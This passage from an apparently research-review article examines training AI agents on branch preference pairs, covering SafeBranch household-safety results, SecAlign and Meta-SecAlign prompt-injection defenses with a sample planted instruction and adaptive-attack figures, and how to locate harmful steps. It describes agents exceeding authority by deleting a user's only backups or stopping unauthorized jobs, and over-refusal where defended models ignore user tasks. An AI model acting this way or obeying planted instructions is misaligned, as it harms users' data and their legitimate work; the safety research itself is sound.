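| Untrained | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.273 |
| Whole-trajectory pairs | 0.656 | 0.000 | 0.256 |
| Whole-trajectory pairs, both successful | 0.594 | 0.000 | 0.333 |
| Branch pairs without SFT warm-up | 0.656 | 0.250 | 0.488 |
| Branch pairs with SFT warm-up | 0.594 | 0.281 | 0.467 |

The untrained agent safely completed one of the 32 tasks. Training on branch pairs raised that number to nine, while either kind of whole-trajectory training lowered it to zero. In one task, the agent had to move a peach from the fridge to a dirty plate. The agent trained on whole trajectories put the peach on the plate and stopped. The agent trained on branch pairs wiped the plate first and closed the fridge afterward.

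The warm-up could have given branch pairs an unfair advantage. *SafeBranch* says that the three preference methods differ only in how they pair outputs, which suggests that all of them had a warm-up, but it doesn't mention one when describing the whole-trajectory runs. Branch pairs completed eight tasks safely without a warm-up, so the warm-up can't account for most of the gap. If neither method were better, one of them would win all eight of these tasks less than 1% of the time. The difference between eight tasks without the warm-up and nine with it is too small to show that the warm-up helped.

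That calculation covers chance differences between tasks but not between training runs, and each version was trained with only one random seed. The researchers also chose each version's best checkpoint by its safe success on the same 32 test tasks, which probably makes the branch-pair scores too high. With the warm-up, safe success was 0.281 after 30 training steps, 0.161 after 50 and 0.034 after 150. But the whole-trajectory versions went through the same selection and their best score was zero, so none of the checkpoints considered completed any task safely.

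The zeros are therefore hard to dismiss, but the shared history may not be the whole explanation. Branch pairs contain safe actions that the agent found with GPT-4o's help. The whole-trajectory pairs came from the agent's own safe and unsafe attempts, and an agent that completes only 3% of tasks safely will produce few good examples of safe success. A stricter comparison would use GPT-4o's feedback to produce complete safe attempts, then pair those with unsafe attempts that began differently. Both datasets would then be built with GPT-4o's help, but only the branch pairs would have shared histories.

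### Keeping the critic at runtime

Developers can also keep the critic running after deployment instead of using it only to help create training data. On the same 32 tasks, an untrained agent with a GPT-4o critic at runtime safely completed 13 (a safe success rate of 0.406), compared with nine for the agent trained on branch pairs. It met 68.0% of the safety conditions, compared with 46.7%, and completed slightly more tasks overall. Its safe success rate was also higher on two variants of the benchmark with added or substituted objects (0.524 against 0.355, and 0.616 against 0.469).

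The runtime critic needs a call to GPT-4o at every step, while the trained agent needs none once it is in use. At an average of eight steps per task, the critic would use as many calls as the whole *SafeBranch* data pipeline after about 235 tasks. If it were called only when a safety rule is violated, which happens 1.76 times per task on average, this would take about 1,066 tasks. These figures leave out the GPU time for collecting data and training the agent.

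A runtime critic still depends on the agent to follow its advice. On the variant with added objects, the researchers examined 46 runs that failed on safety. In 34 of them, the critic detected a hazard at the end and identified the missing step, such as closing a cabinet, but the agent's new plan left that step out again.

The runtime critic is also triggered by the same rules that determine the safety score, an advantage it would often lack outside a benchmark. A developer who had a rule that detects someone wiping a running fan could simply block the action. The trained agent needs such rules only during data collection, so it can be useful where nobody has written them.

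## What agents learn from branch pairs

The training in *SafeBranch* can replace written safety rules only if the agent applies what it learned to situations outside the 475 training pairs. A higher safety score doesn't show that it does, because the agent could get the same score by learning any of at least four things. It could have learned to avoid one action in one setting, to recognize a kind of hazard, to rely on a cue that accompanies the right answer only in training, or to do less in general.

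These lessons predict different behavior once the task changes. Suppose training on the disk-space pair has stopped an agent from deleting the backups. The trainer then tries it on four disks, with any training cue absent:

| What the agent learned | The original disk | The only copies of family photos | Backups the user has said can go | Nothing but caches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid deleting backups | Asks | Deletes them | Leaves them | Clears them |
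| Recognize irreplaceable files | Asks | Asks | Deletes them | Clears them |
| Depend on a cue | Deletes the backups | Deletes them | Deletes them | Clears them |
| Do less | Stops | Leaves them | Leaves them | Leaves them |

Real agents probably learn a mixture. The last two columns matter because an agent that refuses everything looks as safe on the photo disk as one that has learned why the photos are important.

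### New scenes and objects

The 32 test tasks in *SafeBranch* were not in the training data, so the improvement on them means that the agent learned more than a list of forbidden actions. The researchers also made 147 variants of the benchmark's tasks by adding an object to the scene, such as a bowl or a carving knife. They made another 138 by replacing the object named in the instruction with one from a category that is never a target in the original benchmark. The safety rules stayed the same.

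| Version of the agent | Task success, added object | Safe success, added object | Task success, new target | Safe success, new target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.899 | 0.051 | 0.803 | 0.048 |
| Whole-trajectory pairs | 0.613 | 0.118 | 0.748 | 0.075 |
| Whole-trajectory pairs, both successful | 0.796 | 0.097 | 0.774 | 0.063 |
| Branch pairs | 0.819 | 0.355 | 0.694 | 0.469 |

The agent trained on branch pairs met 58.9% of the safety conditions with an added object and 79.5% with a new target, up from 24.3% and 29.5%. Its safer behavior therefore doesn't depend on seeing the same objects as in training.

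Adding objects is a weaker test than it may seem, because the rules are unchanged and an agent that always closes the cabinet passes whether or not it has noticed the knife beside it. The researchers also built the variants from the benchmark's tasks and don't say they used only the 32 test tasks, so some variants may closely resemble training tasks.

Results by type of hazard give a better idea of what carried over. These counts combine the test tasks with both sets of variants:

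| Type of hazard | Safety conditions met | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Falling object | 31 of 42 | 74% |
| Chemical | 92 of 149 | 62% |
| Collision or tripping | 199 of 360 | 55% |
| Electric shock | 11 of 32 | 34% |
| Food contamination | 15 of 48 | 31% |
| Fire | 8 of 36 | 22% |
| Water spill | 1 of 13 | 8% |
| All | 357 of 680 | 53% |

Three quarters of the conditions involve either collision and tripping hazards, usually a door or drawer left open, or chemical hazards, which often involve storing a cleaning product. A habit of closing doors and putting things away could therefore explain much of the average. An agent that had learned the broader principle of undoing what it starts would also turn off taps, but this one met only one of the 13 conditions on water spills.

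*SafeBranch* does not give this breakdown for the untrained agent, so the gain for each type is unknown. The overall 53% is also lower than the recall in the main results for either set of variants, so the two calculations must differ. The counts are more useful for comparing hazards than for measuring the total improvement.

### Hazards with no training pairs

*SafeBranch* reports a further gain on SafetyALFRED, from 0.274 to 0.438, and describes it as transfer between simulators. However, the training method seems to have transferred rather than the trained agent, since the researchers trained on 367 pairs built from SafetyALFRED's own recordings. The two types of hazard without pairs are a natural test of whether the training generalizes to other hazards.

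| Type of hazard | Training pairs | Correct actions, untrained | Correct actions, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 123 | 0.034 | 0.428 |
| Appliance misuse | 100 | 0.048 | 0.202 |
| Unsanitary conditions | 144 | 0.630 | 0.711 |
| Falls and trips | 0 | 0.000 | 0.078 |
| Food spoilage | 0 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| All | 367 | 0.274 | 0.438 |

Accuracy on spoilage didn't change, and accuracy on falls and trips rose only slightly. Learning to correct one kind of hazard, such as a phone in a sink, apparently did little to teach the agent to correct another, such as an open fridge.

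The same base model's behavior before safety training suggests a reason. In *SafetyALFRED*, Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models whether a scene was hazardous and separately asked them to act in it. With a text description of the scene, Qwen3-VL-32B identified 75.7% of appliance misuse cases but took the right action in only 0.7%. For property damage, the figures were 60.4% and 1.9%. It identified only 9.5% of spoilage hazards and 16.0% of falls and trips, the two types that later produced no pairs.

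Branch pairs may work mainly by getting an agent to act on hazards it can already identify. When *SafeBranch*'s untrained agent checked its own proposed actions, its accuracy rose from 0.274 to 0.323, which also suggests it had some knowledge it wasn't using. But the pattern is based on only five types of hazard, and Qwen3-VL-32B identified far fewer cases of appliance misuse and property damage from images alone (7.1% and 18.2%).

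The SafetyALFRED scores measure single decisions. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues give the agent the correct history at every step so that earlier mistakes can't affect later ones, and they accept only one action as the remedy for each hazard. This isolates the agent's response to a hazard but doesn't show whether it would reach that point by itself or finish the task afterward. The training and test data may also overlap. *SafeBranch* describes the test recordings as held out, but the 736 hazards searched for pairs seem to come from the full collection.

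### The cost in completed tasks

Training on branch pairs raised the number of tasks the agent completed safely from one to nine out of 32 test tasks, while its total completions fell from 21 to 19. Merely doing less would not have increased the number of safe completions. In nine of the ten unsafe completions after training, the agent left a hazard in place at the end, so most of the remaining violations were omissions.

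However, training lowered task success by 0.062 on the test tasks, 0.080 with added objects and 0.109 with new targets. *IS-Bench* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, found a similar trade-off without training, in which reasoning about safety made agents safer but less successful at their tasks.

Training on these pairs doesn't always lower task success. *SafeBranch* also reports training on them with APO-zero, a related preference objective, without an SFT warm-up. On tasks with new targets, task success rose from 0.803 to 0.870 and safe success from 0.048 to 0.391. On tasks with added objects, however, task success fell to 0.796.

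With the SFT warm-up and DPO, task success fell with longer training, from 0.594 after 30 steps to 0.517 after 110 and 0.310 after 150. The agent seems to have lost some of its general ability. Excessive caution doesn't explain the decline well, because by step 150 only about one in nine completed tasks was safe. Task success was lower still with SFT alone, at 0.094 after 60 steps and 0.281 after 90. With DPO alone it was still 0.594 after 210 steps, so the sharp declines occurred only in the versions that included SFT. Each version had only one training run, however.

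All the pairs come from moments just before a violation, so a precaution is always the right answer in training. The agent never sees a case in which the fan is already off and it should go ahead and wipe. Testing the trained agent on tasks with no hazard would show directly whether it takes needless precautions. IS-Bench has 51 tasks with no defined safety risk, and SafetyALFRED includes 163 recordings with no added hazard. Either set could work, but the main results in *SafeBranch* cover only tasks with hazards.

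### When the hint stays in the prompt

The researchers had removed GPT-4o's feedback from the training prompts. To test whether this mattered, they trained other agents on the same data with the feedback left in, then tested every agent without feedback.

| Training method | Safe success, hint removed | Safe success, hint kept | Task success, hint removed | Task success, hint kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
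| SFT and DPO | 0.281 | 0.138 | 0.594 | 0.690 |
| DPO only | 0.250 | 0.133 | 0.656 | 0.600 |
| SFT only | 0.219 | 0.000 | 0.594 | 0.714 |

Keeping the hint roughly halved safe success with DPO, from 0.281 to 0.138, and reduced it to zero with SFT alone. These rates come from small numbers of tasks. The first is nine of 32, and the second is probably four of 29, since some runs did not finish. But keeping the hint lowered safe success for all three methods.

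One example suggests that the agent trained with hints depended on them. On the fan-cleaning task, it again proposed wiping the running fan. Its written reasoning cited guidance to turn the fan off first, although the prompt contained none. The agent trained without hints noted that the towel was wet and the fan was running, and turned the fan off.

The experiment lacks a useful test of whether the agent trained with hints becomes safe whenever it receives one. If it did, that would confirm dependence on the hint. If it stayed unsafe, the hint might simply have made training less effective. The dependence was also only partial, since with SFT and DPO this agent still met 42.5% of the safety conditions, compared with 46.7% when the hint was removed.

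### Instructions planted in data

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) used branch pairs to defend models against prompt injection. Each history contains a user's request and some data with a planted instruction. The preferred reply follows the user's request, and the rejected reply follows the planted instruction. For example, the user might ask for a recipe, and the data might read "Omelette. What are the origins of yoga?" The preferred reply gives an omelette recipe, and the rejected one answers the question about yoga.

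These pairs take little work to make because nobody has to judge them. The trainer takes two examples from an ordinary instruction dataset and inserts one example's instruction into the other's data. The examples' existing answers then become the preferred and rejected replies.

In the original tests on two instruction-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the strongest attacks succeeded 1% and 8% of the time after training, down from 89% and 97%. Chen and colleagues found no loss of usefulness, but they measured usefulness on chat-style requests, not on agents' tasks.

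Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Llama-3.3-70B in *Meta-SecAlign*, and the agent became almost useless. They tested it on AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks involving tools such as email and file readers, and on WASP, which tests web navigation. Their revised method is also called Meta-SecAlign.

| Llama-3.3-70B | Untrained | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
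| AgentDojo tasks completed | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed under attack | 43.4% | 7.9% | 79.5% |
| AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| WASP tasks completed | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| WASP attacks that succeeded | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0% |

On AgentDojo, SecAlign stopped every attack, but the agent also stopped doing the user's tasks. SecAlign's training data had always put the planted instruction at the end, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the user's request comes after a system message with its own instructions, so the model ignored the request and often returned an empty reply.

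Smaller models trained with SecAlign show the same weakness on harmless text. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests prompts that each contain two ordinary exam questions. On difficult science questions, a Llama-3 model refused the first question 4% of the time and the second 50% after the defensive training, up from 0% and 8% before it.

### Removing the shortcut

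Meta-SecAlign changed the position of the planted instruction and the source of the replies in each pair. The instruction came at the start of the data in 45% of examples and at the end in another 45%. In the remaining 10%, it imitated a finished conversation followed by a new request, which has to come at the end. The model being trained wrote both replies, one to the clean request and one to the planted instruction alone. This produced 19,157 pairs.

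Self-written replies and varied positions for the planted instruction both mattered. When the agent trained on its own replies but the planted instruction always came at the end, it completed 15.5% of AgentDojo tasks. Varying the position raised this to 84.5%. With varied positions but replies from an older OpenAI model, the agent again completed 15.5%. With replies from GPT-5, it completed 57.7%, and 7.7% of attacks succeeded, compared with 1.9% when the replies were self-written. Training on a stronger model's replies therefore worked less well than training on the agent's own.

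The untrained Llama model often failed to call a tool or repeated the same calls. Training happened to remove these faults, so the rise from 59.8% to 84.5% isn't evidence of a general benefit from safety training. On three other models, Meta-SecAlign lowered AgentDojo task completion by 1.0 to 2.1 percentage points, which is a better estimate of its effect on performance.

Two further tests suggest the revised training taught more than a new positional rule. Chen and colleagues hid several versions of an instruction in the middle of news articles, a position mostly absent from the training data. The untrained model obeyed in 52.9% of cases and the trained one in none. They also asked the models to rewrite commands found in the data without carrying them out. The share of correct rewrites rose from 19.8% to 78.9% after training, so the trained model had not simply learned to skip text that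 looks like an instruction.

The problem is harder when the agent needs to follow some instructions in the data, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks that all contain such helpful instructions. Two filters that screen tool results for planted instructions cut GPT-4o's completion rate from 53.3% to 0% and 10%. The 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model completed 55.0% of the tasks, compared with 10.0% for its untrained version, so it was not ignoring everything in the data. However, it was only slightly more secure. Attacks succeeded 9.0% of the time, compared with 11.9% for the untrained version, which completed so few of its own tasks that it may also have been bad at completing an attacker's.

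In later, stronger tests, attackers who adapted their text to the trained model usually succeeded. Peng, Lian and colleagues found in *SecOPD* (2026) that such attacks succeeded 94.0% of the time against a Meta-SecAlign version of Qwen3.6-27B. They attribute this partly to training on preferences between whole replies. A reply that answers the user and then also obeys the attacker matches neither reply in the pair, and a single label can't show which part was wrong.

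### Recognition within limits

The evidence best supports the view that household agents learn to recognize the kinds of hazard that appear in the pairs. The agent handled new tasks and objects, but it improved little or not at all on kinds of hazard that the pairs didn't cover. Some of its improvement may come from a habit of tidying up. It also completed somewhat fewer tasks. The agent came to depend on the critic's hint when the hint stayed in the prompt.

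What software agents learn from branch pairs depends on how the trainer built the pairs. SecAlign taught agents a positional cue that made them do less, while Meta-SecAlign taught models to treat instructions in data as data, at least against ordinary attacks. Meta-SecAlign's defense relies on a separate message type that marks untrusted text, so it doesn't protect an agent that has to work out for itself which text to trust.

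Neither line of work covers the disk-space agent, which misjudges what its user would want to keep even though nobody has attacked it. These experiments also didn't test whether the lessons persist through later training, which Plaut did test for whole-trajectory pairs. To teach the agent to protect irreplaceable files in general, a trainer would need pairs with several kinds of file and would have to test the agent on other kinds, including some it should delete.

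## Choosing the step to correct when harm builds up

Every pair that teaches an agent to protect files needs a step where the corrected trajectory branches off from the unsafe one. If a single command does all the damage, the trainer can branch just before it. But an agent can also lose a user's data through several actions that would each have been harmless without the others, and then it's less clear which action the trainer should correct.

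Suppose the nearly full disk holds a project folder, and an hourly job saves snapshots of the folder to the same disk. At step 6, the agent stops the job so that the disk won't fill up again. At step 8, it lists the old snapshots, and the output includes a note that they are the folder's only backup. It measures their size at step 9 and removes them at step 10. At step 14, it deletes the project folder, which is now the only copy.

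Leaving out any one of steps 6, 10 and 14 would have saved most or all of the data. If the job had kept running, it would have made a fresh snapshot before step 14. If the old snapshots had survived, the user could have restored most of the folder from them. Without the final deletion, the user would not have needed to restore anything.

### Four candidate steps

Researchers have used several definitions of the step that matters in a trajectory that ends badly:

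- The *first violation* is the earliest action that breaks a rule. *DreamGuard* (2026) uses a stricter version, the earliest action that would itself cause a concrete hazard, so an action that merely looks sensitive doesn't count.
- The *step that made harm likely* is the one at which the chance of a bad outcome rises most. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) applies a similar idea to failed tasks, choosing the step at which the cumulative reward drops most steeply.
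- The *last preventable step* is the latest one at which a different action could still have led to a safe finish.
- The *first recognizable step* is the earliest one at which the agent had seen enough to know about the danger.

*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor that watches another agent and decides before each action whether to ask a question, stop the agent or let it proceed. For each unsafe trajectory, the researchers label the first recognizable step, the violation and the last preventable step, and they assume that these occur in that order.

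The disk-space example doesn't follow that order. The user authorized deletions but not changes to scheduled jobs, so stopping the job at step 6 is the first violation under a fixed list of authorized changes. The agent learns from the result of step 8 that the snapshots are the only backup, so step 9 is the first recognizable step.

### How the risk rises

To find the step that made harm likely, let $\rho(c_t)$ be the probability that the attempt ends in data loss if the agent carries on from history $c_t$ in its usual way. The rise at step $t$ is

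$$\delta_t = \rho(c_{t+1}) - \rho(c_t).$$

Suppose the agent stops the snapshot job in half of its attempts. After stopping the job, it removes the old snapshots 20% of the time, and after removing them, it deletes the project folder 70% of the time. The loss requires all three actions, so the risk at the start is $0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.07$. Each of these actions the agent takes removes one factor from the product and so raises the risk.

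| Step | Action | Risk before | Risk after | Rise | Definition that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Stop the snapshot job | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.07 | First violation |
| 9 | Measure the old snapshots | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 | First recognizable step |
| 10 | Remove the old snapshots | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.56 | Step that made harm likely |
| 14 | Delete the project folder | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.30 | Last preventable step |

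The four definitions select four different steps. A pair at step 6 would teach the agent to leave scheduled jobs alone, and a pair at step 9 would teach it to ask about the snapshots instead of measuring them. A pair at step 10 would teach it to keep a folder's only backup, and a pair at step 14 would teach it to keep the only remaining copy.

The rise in risk at a step depends on the agent's habits as well as on the action. The risk before a step is an average over the agent's possible next actions, so it already includes the mistakes the agent usually makes. If the agent removed the old snapshots 95% of the time instead of 20%, the risk just before step 10 would be 0.665, and removing them would raise it by only 0.035. The largest rise would then be at step 6, from 0.33 to 0.67. Removing the only backup would be just as dangerous as before, but a trainer who looked for the largest rise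 would correct the agent for stopping the job instead.

A branch pair can avoid this problem because it compares two particular actions. The risk is 0.70 if the agent removes the snapshots and zero if it keeps them permanently. That difference doesn't depend on how often the agent makes either choice.

### Branching too early or too late

Suppose training at one of these three steps halves the chance that the agent takes the action there and changes nothing else. Whichever step is chosen, the overall risk also halves, from 7 losses per 100 attempts to 3.5. But the choice of step affects how many other attempts change.

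| Action that becomes half as likely | Attempts that include it, per 100 | Attempts that change | Losses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the snapshot job | 50 | 25 | 3.5 |
| Remove the old snapshots | 10 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Then delete the project folder | 7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Correcting step 6 changes 25 attempts to prevent 3.5 losses. Stopping a job that is filling a disk is often sensible maintenance, and no data are lost in 86% of the attempts where this agent does it. Correcting step 9 would be worse, because measuring the snapshots adds no risk and the agent needs to know their size to ask the user a sensible question. The danger was already visible at that step, but as *StepGuard* points out, a history can contain a source of risk and still be safe if the agent handles it correctly.

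Gu and colleagues built training data that penalize this kind of early reaction. They paired 512 unsafe trajectories with harmless versions that are identical up to the violation and then differ in one detail, such as a permission or a recipient. A monitor that intervenes before that point therefore interrupts the harmless version too. Under their labeling instructions, harmless information gathering also does not count as a violation merely because the agent later does something unsafe.

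Branching late avoids these unnecessary changes but leaves fewer good alternatives. At step 14, the agent can still save the current files, but the old snapshots are gone. Even if training at step 14 worked every time, 10 users in 100 would lose their earlier versions. The disk may also still be too full, so the agent can do little except refuse or ask. One step later, it can only try to recover the files and tell the user what happened. A pair from that point could teach the agent to report the loss honestly, but not to prevent it.

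Step 10 is probably the best single step to correct, because doing so changes only five attempts and protects the earlier versions as well as the current files.

### Several pairs from one attempt

The trainer can also correct more than one step. Halving the probabilities at both step 10 and step 14 would reduce the losses to 1.75 per 100 attempts. The second pair is useful because training on the first won't always stop the agent from removing the snapshots. Its history includes that removal, so it teaches the agent what to do after the mistake. The fan-cleaning run in *SafeBranch* produced two pairs for a different reason, since the running fan and the open tap were separate hazards.

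*SafeBranch* also provides some evidence on hazards that build up over several steps. In 390 of its 743 candidate pairs (52%), explaining why the rejected action was unsafe required information from an earlier action or state. After the rollback, 255 of the 390 new branches (65%) avoided the same hazard.

A pair doesn't have to branch at an earlier step just because the danger depends on one. Each pair includes the full history, so it can show the agent that an action is dangerous because of something it did earlier. In the disk-space example, the deletion at step 14 is dangerous because of steps 6 and 10, but a pair that branches at step 14 is still sound.

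When a hazard remains at the end of a task, the critic in *SafeBranch* prefers to correct the latest step where a change can remove it. This is close to choosing the last preventable step. Under this rule, it would correct step 14 in the disk-space example, because leaving the folder alone would be enough to save it.

The other 135 branches ran into the same hazard again. The critic may have chosen the wrong step or given poor advice. *SafeBranch* lists both as limitations but doesn't report how often each occurred. Filtering and review removed 110 of the 743 candidates, so at least 25 pairs from these failed branches stayed in the pool. Such a pair could still be sound if the new action was right and the agent recreated the hazard later.

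Sometimes no single step stands out as the harmful one. In the example of the thirty nightly backups, suppose each backup has a 1% chance of being the one the user will need. Each deletion then raises the risk by the same 0.01, so looking for the largest rise doesn't identify a step to correct. A trainer could instead write a rule, such as keeping one backup per week, and branch where the agent first breaks it. Another option is a continuation pair that starts before the first deletion, where the preferred continuation keeps one backup per week and the rejected one deletes all but the last. This pair captures the pattern of deletions but spreads the training signal over dozens of actions.

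### Asking a model to find the step

Someone has to find these steps in thousands of trajectories, and the obvious approach is to ask a language model. Most evidence on how well this works comes from failed tasks rather than unsafe behavior. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents in which human annotators marked the decisive error. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models on Who&When, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models named the right step in 43% to 52% of the short runs (9 steps on average) and 25% to 39% of the long ones (29 steps on average).

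These scores are much better than guessing, which would find the step about 11% of the time on short runs and 3% on long ones. But a trainer who relied on the best of these models would still correct the wrong step in about half the pairs from short runs. Specialized methods haven't clearly done better on the same benchmark. *FALAT* (2026) traces dependencies between steps and reached 46.0% on the short runs and 29.1% on the long ones, using older models.

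Artificial errors are far easier to find than natural ones. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small classifier on the words and characters in each step. It located 90.9% of the errors deliberately inserted into trajectories, but only 27.1% and 37.5% of natural errors on two other benchmarks. Part of this gap comes from trajectory length, since choosing a step at random was right about 31% of the time on the inserted errors and only 9% and 12% of the time on the natural ones. On agent frameworks absent from its training data, the classifier scored 49.0%, about the same as always choosing the last step (49.4%). A high score on inserted errors is therefore poor evidence that a method could choose which step to branch from when an agent makes its own mistakes.

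People don't always agree on which step caused a failure either. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked the faulty steps in 289 runs and differed on which step had caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. Some of these disagreements were about strategy. If one expert thinks an agent should have searched the web first and another thinks writing code was a reasonable start, they will put the mistake at different steps. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64 for the decisive step before discussing their answers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Because the benchmarks accept only one answer as correct, these disagreements make models look somewhat worse than they are.

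Explicit safety rules could reduce this ambiguity by settling whether an action was a violation, but choosing when to intervene is still difficult when each action looks harmless. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,139 simulated trajectories in which danger develops gradually. In one, a tool result shows that some files carry a tag for critical assets, and the agent later skips the confirmation and deletes them in a batch. A monitor should stop the agent after the first sign of danger and before the step that makes the harm irreversible.

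The 16 models that Sun and colleagues tested stopped the agent too early in 46.6% of trajectories on average, and too late in only 0.4%. GPT-4o scored best, with 40.7% of its interventions coming at the right time and identifying the right type of risk. It may have been helped by having written the first draft of the labels, although human reviewers agreed with 90.4% of the final labels. Most of the models are old, so newer ones may do better. Many of the weaker models reacted to alarming words, and their performance largely collapsed when Sun and colleagues replaced those words with neutral ones. If a trainer used such a model to choose branching steps, many pairs would probably teach the agent to avoid harmless preparation.

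Training improves timing, but not enough to make the labels dependable. The 8-billion-parameter StepSafe monitor first intervened at the last preventable step in 29.3% of 1,260 unsafe trajectories, and it missed 10.9% altogether. The 4-billion-parameter version's first intervention was on average 1.94 steps from the violation. In the disk-space example, an error of two steps could move the correction from removing the snapshots to listing them. A language model also produced the labels used to calculate these figures, and a second model checked them.

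### Testing a step by acting again

A trainer who can roll an agent back to earlier steps can measure the risk at each one instead of relying on judgment. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted two coding agents from intermediate points in 107 failed attempts and estimated the chance of success from each point. They then compared these estimates with the mistakes that four leading language models had identified.

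The models did poorly in this comparison. Judges from different model families chose exactly the same step in only 21 of 57 cases. For 66% of the labels, the agent's chance of success didn't drop at the labeled step, and the judges named the decisive step in only 7 of 188 answers. The two newest judges also found mistakes in 8 of 10 and 10 of 10 *successful* attempts. Restarting at the point Shen and colleagues measured raised the expected success rate from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at the step a judge chose lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08.

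These results don't show that 66% of the labels were useless for training. An agent's chance of success won't fall much at a mistake it nearly always makes, just as the risk hardly rises at step 10 if the agent nearly always removes the snapshots. If the same agent is restarted just before such a mistake, it will probably repeat it. But a branch pair supplies a different action at that point, so correcting the step could still help.

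In *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) test whether a correction leads to success. Their method, CSO, uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet to propose five alternative actions at each step of a failed attempt and to score them along with the agent's own action. If the agent's action scores low and an alternative scores high, CSO substitutes the alternative and lets the agent continue the task. It creates an action pair only if the new attempt succeeds.

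CSO trained its 8-billion-parameter agent on just 16% of the steps, and the agent answered 49.5% of the questions in a text-only version of GAIA, a test of research and tool use. That was 37% more than the agent it started from and at least 5 percentage points better than ETO, IPR and a version that created pairs at every step. Choosing steps carefully can therefore help make agents more capable, though Li and colleagues didn't test safety.

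However, a single successful continuation is weak evidence that the original action was the mistake. Suppose the agent would succeed 30% of the time from some point in a trajectory, whichever action it took there. If CSO tried five alternatives, there would be an 83% chance that at least one succeeded, and the harmless original action would then become the rejected half of a pair. The problem is worse for rare harms. At step 9 of the disk-space example, the agent could do almost anything else and still avoid losing data at least 86% of the time. A trainer who replaced the snapshot measurement with another harmless command and saw a safe ending might conclude that the measurement had caused the loss.

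Running too few continuations can also misidentify the last step at which harm could be prevented. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), a study of robot control models, ran four continuations from each restored state to find the point of no return. *Deep Dense Exploration for LLM Reinforcement Learning via Pivot-Driven Resampling* (2026) used eight and counted a history as recoverable if at least one succeeded. After the agent removes the snapshots at step 10, the risk of loss is 0.70. Four continuations would all end in loss 24% of the time, making step 10 look like the last chance to prevent it. With eight continuations, this would happen 6% of the time.

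Smaller effects take more continuations to detect. About five from each history would usually be enough to detect the rise of 0.56 at step 10, but the rise of 0.07 at step 6 would take about 150. Many safety failures are rarer than the one in this example, so measuring every step of every trajectory would take a lot of compute. It also isn't possible when the agent's actions affect systems the trainer can't restore.

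A branch pair is useful as long as the preferred action leads to less harm than the rejected one from the same history. A trainer therefore doesn't need to find the decisive step, which present methods can't reliably identify from a transcript. The trainer can have a model propose several steps, run both actions several times from each, and discard pairs that show no clear difference in harm. At step 10, removing the snapshots would usually lead to data loss, and keeping them would not. At step 9, measuring the snapshots would lead to data loss about as often as running another harmless command, so the trainer would drop that pair.

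## What the preferred action should be

Once the trainer has chosen a step, the pair still needs a preferred action. Instead of deleting the only backups, the agent could refuse the task, ask the user about them, or free space another way, such as by clearing a cache. DPO discourages the deletion in all three cases. In the earlier numerical example, suppose the 10% of cases listed as "anything else" are refusals. Two updates then cut the probability of deleting the backups from 0.600 to 0.286 if the preferred action is refusing or asking, and to 0.237 if it is clearing a cache, which starts out twice as likely as either. A test on the original disk would therefore barely distinguish the three choices. They differ more in how they affect the agent's behavior on other tasks.

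### When each action is right

A *refusal* ends the task without doing what the user wanted. *Asking for confirmation* pauses the task until the user gives permission or supplies a fact. A *safe completion* reaches the user's goal by a route that avoids the hazard.

| Preferred action | When it is right | In the disk-space task | Habit it could teach if overused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The goal is harmful, or no safe route exists and no answer from the user would open one | Right if the user wants to wipe a colleague's disk to hide evidence | Turning down ordinary work that sounds risky |
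| Asking | The agent lacks authority or information that the user can supply | Ask whether the old backups still matter | Interrupting the user about decisions the agent could make itself |
| Safe completion | The agent can reach the goal within its authority and without the hazard | Clear caches that programs will rebuild | Pressing on when no safe route exists |

In the original disk-space task, refusing is wrong because the goal is ordinary and the agent can safely do at least part of the work. The user wanted as much space as possible, so the best response is probably to clear the caches first and then ask one question about the backups, giving their size and date. If the user had only needed a certain amount of space and clearing the caches freed enough, the agent would have no reason to ask.

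The right action can also change during a task. If the user replies that the agent may delete the backups, doing so becomes a safe completion. If the user says to keep them and the caches are already gone, the agent should report how much space it freed and stop.

### Ordinary tasks with an added hazard

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on both refusals and safe completions. Their system, SCOPE, is for computer-use agents, which look at screenshots and operate a desktop computer with a mouse and keyboard.

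The training tasks come in pairs. Language models first write an ordinary task, its starting files and a program that checks the result. Before accepting the task, the system tests the checker on a correct result and on several that contain plausible mistakes. It then makes a second version with a hazard, such as a deceptive pop-up, a fake copy of a website or a note containing malicious instructions. The user's goal and the checker stay the same, and the agent can always finish the task safely. On a fake website, for instance, it can type the official address into the browser and continue.

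A detector looks for the hazard after every action, so an agent that triggers it and then restores the original state still fails. The reward for an attempt $\tau$ is

$$r(\tau) = r_c(\tau)\,r_s(\tau),$$

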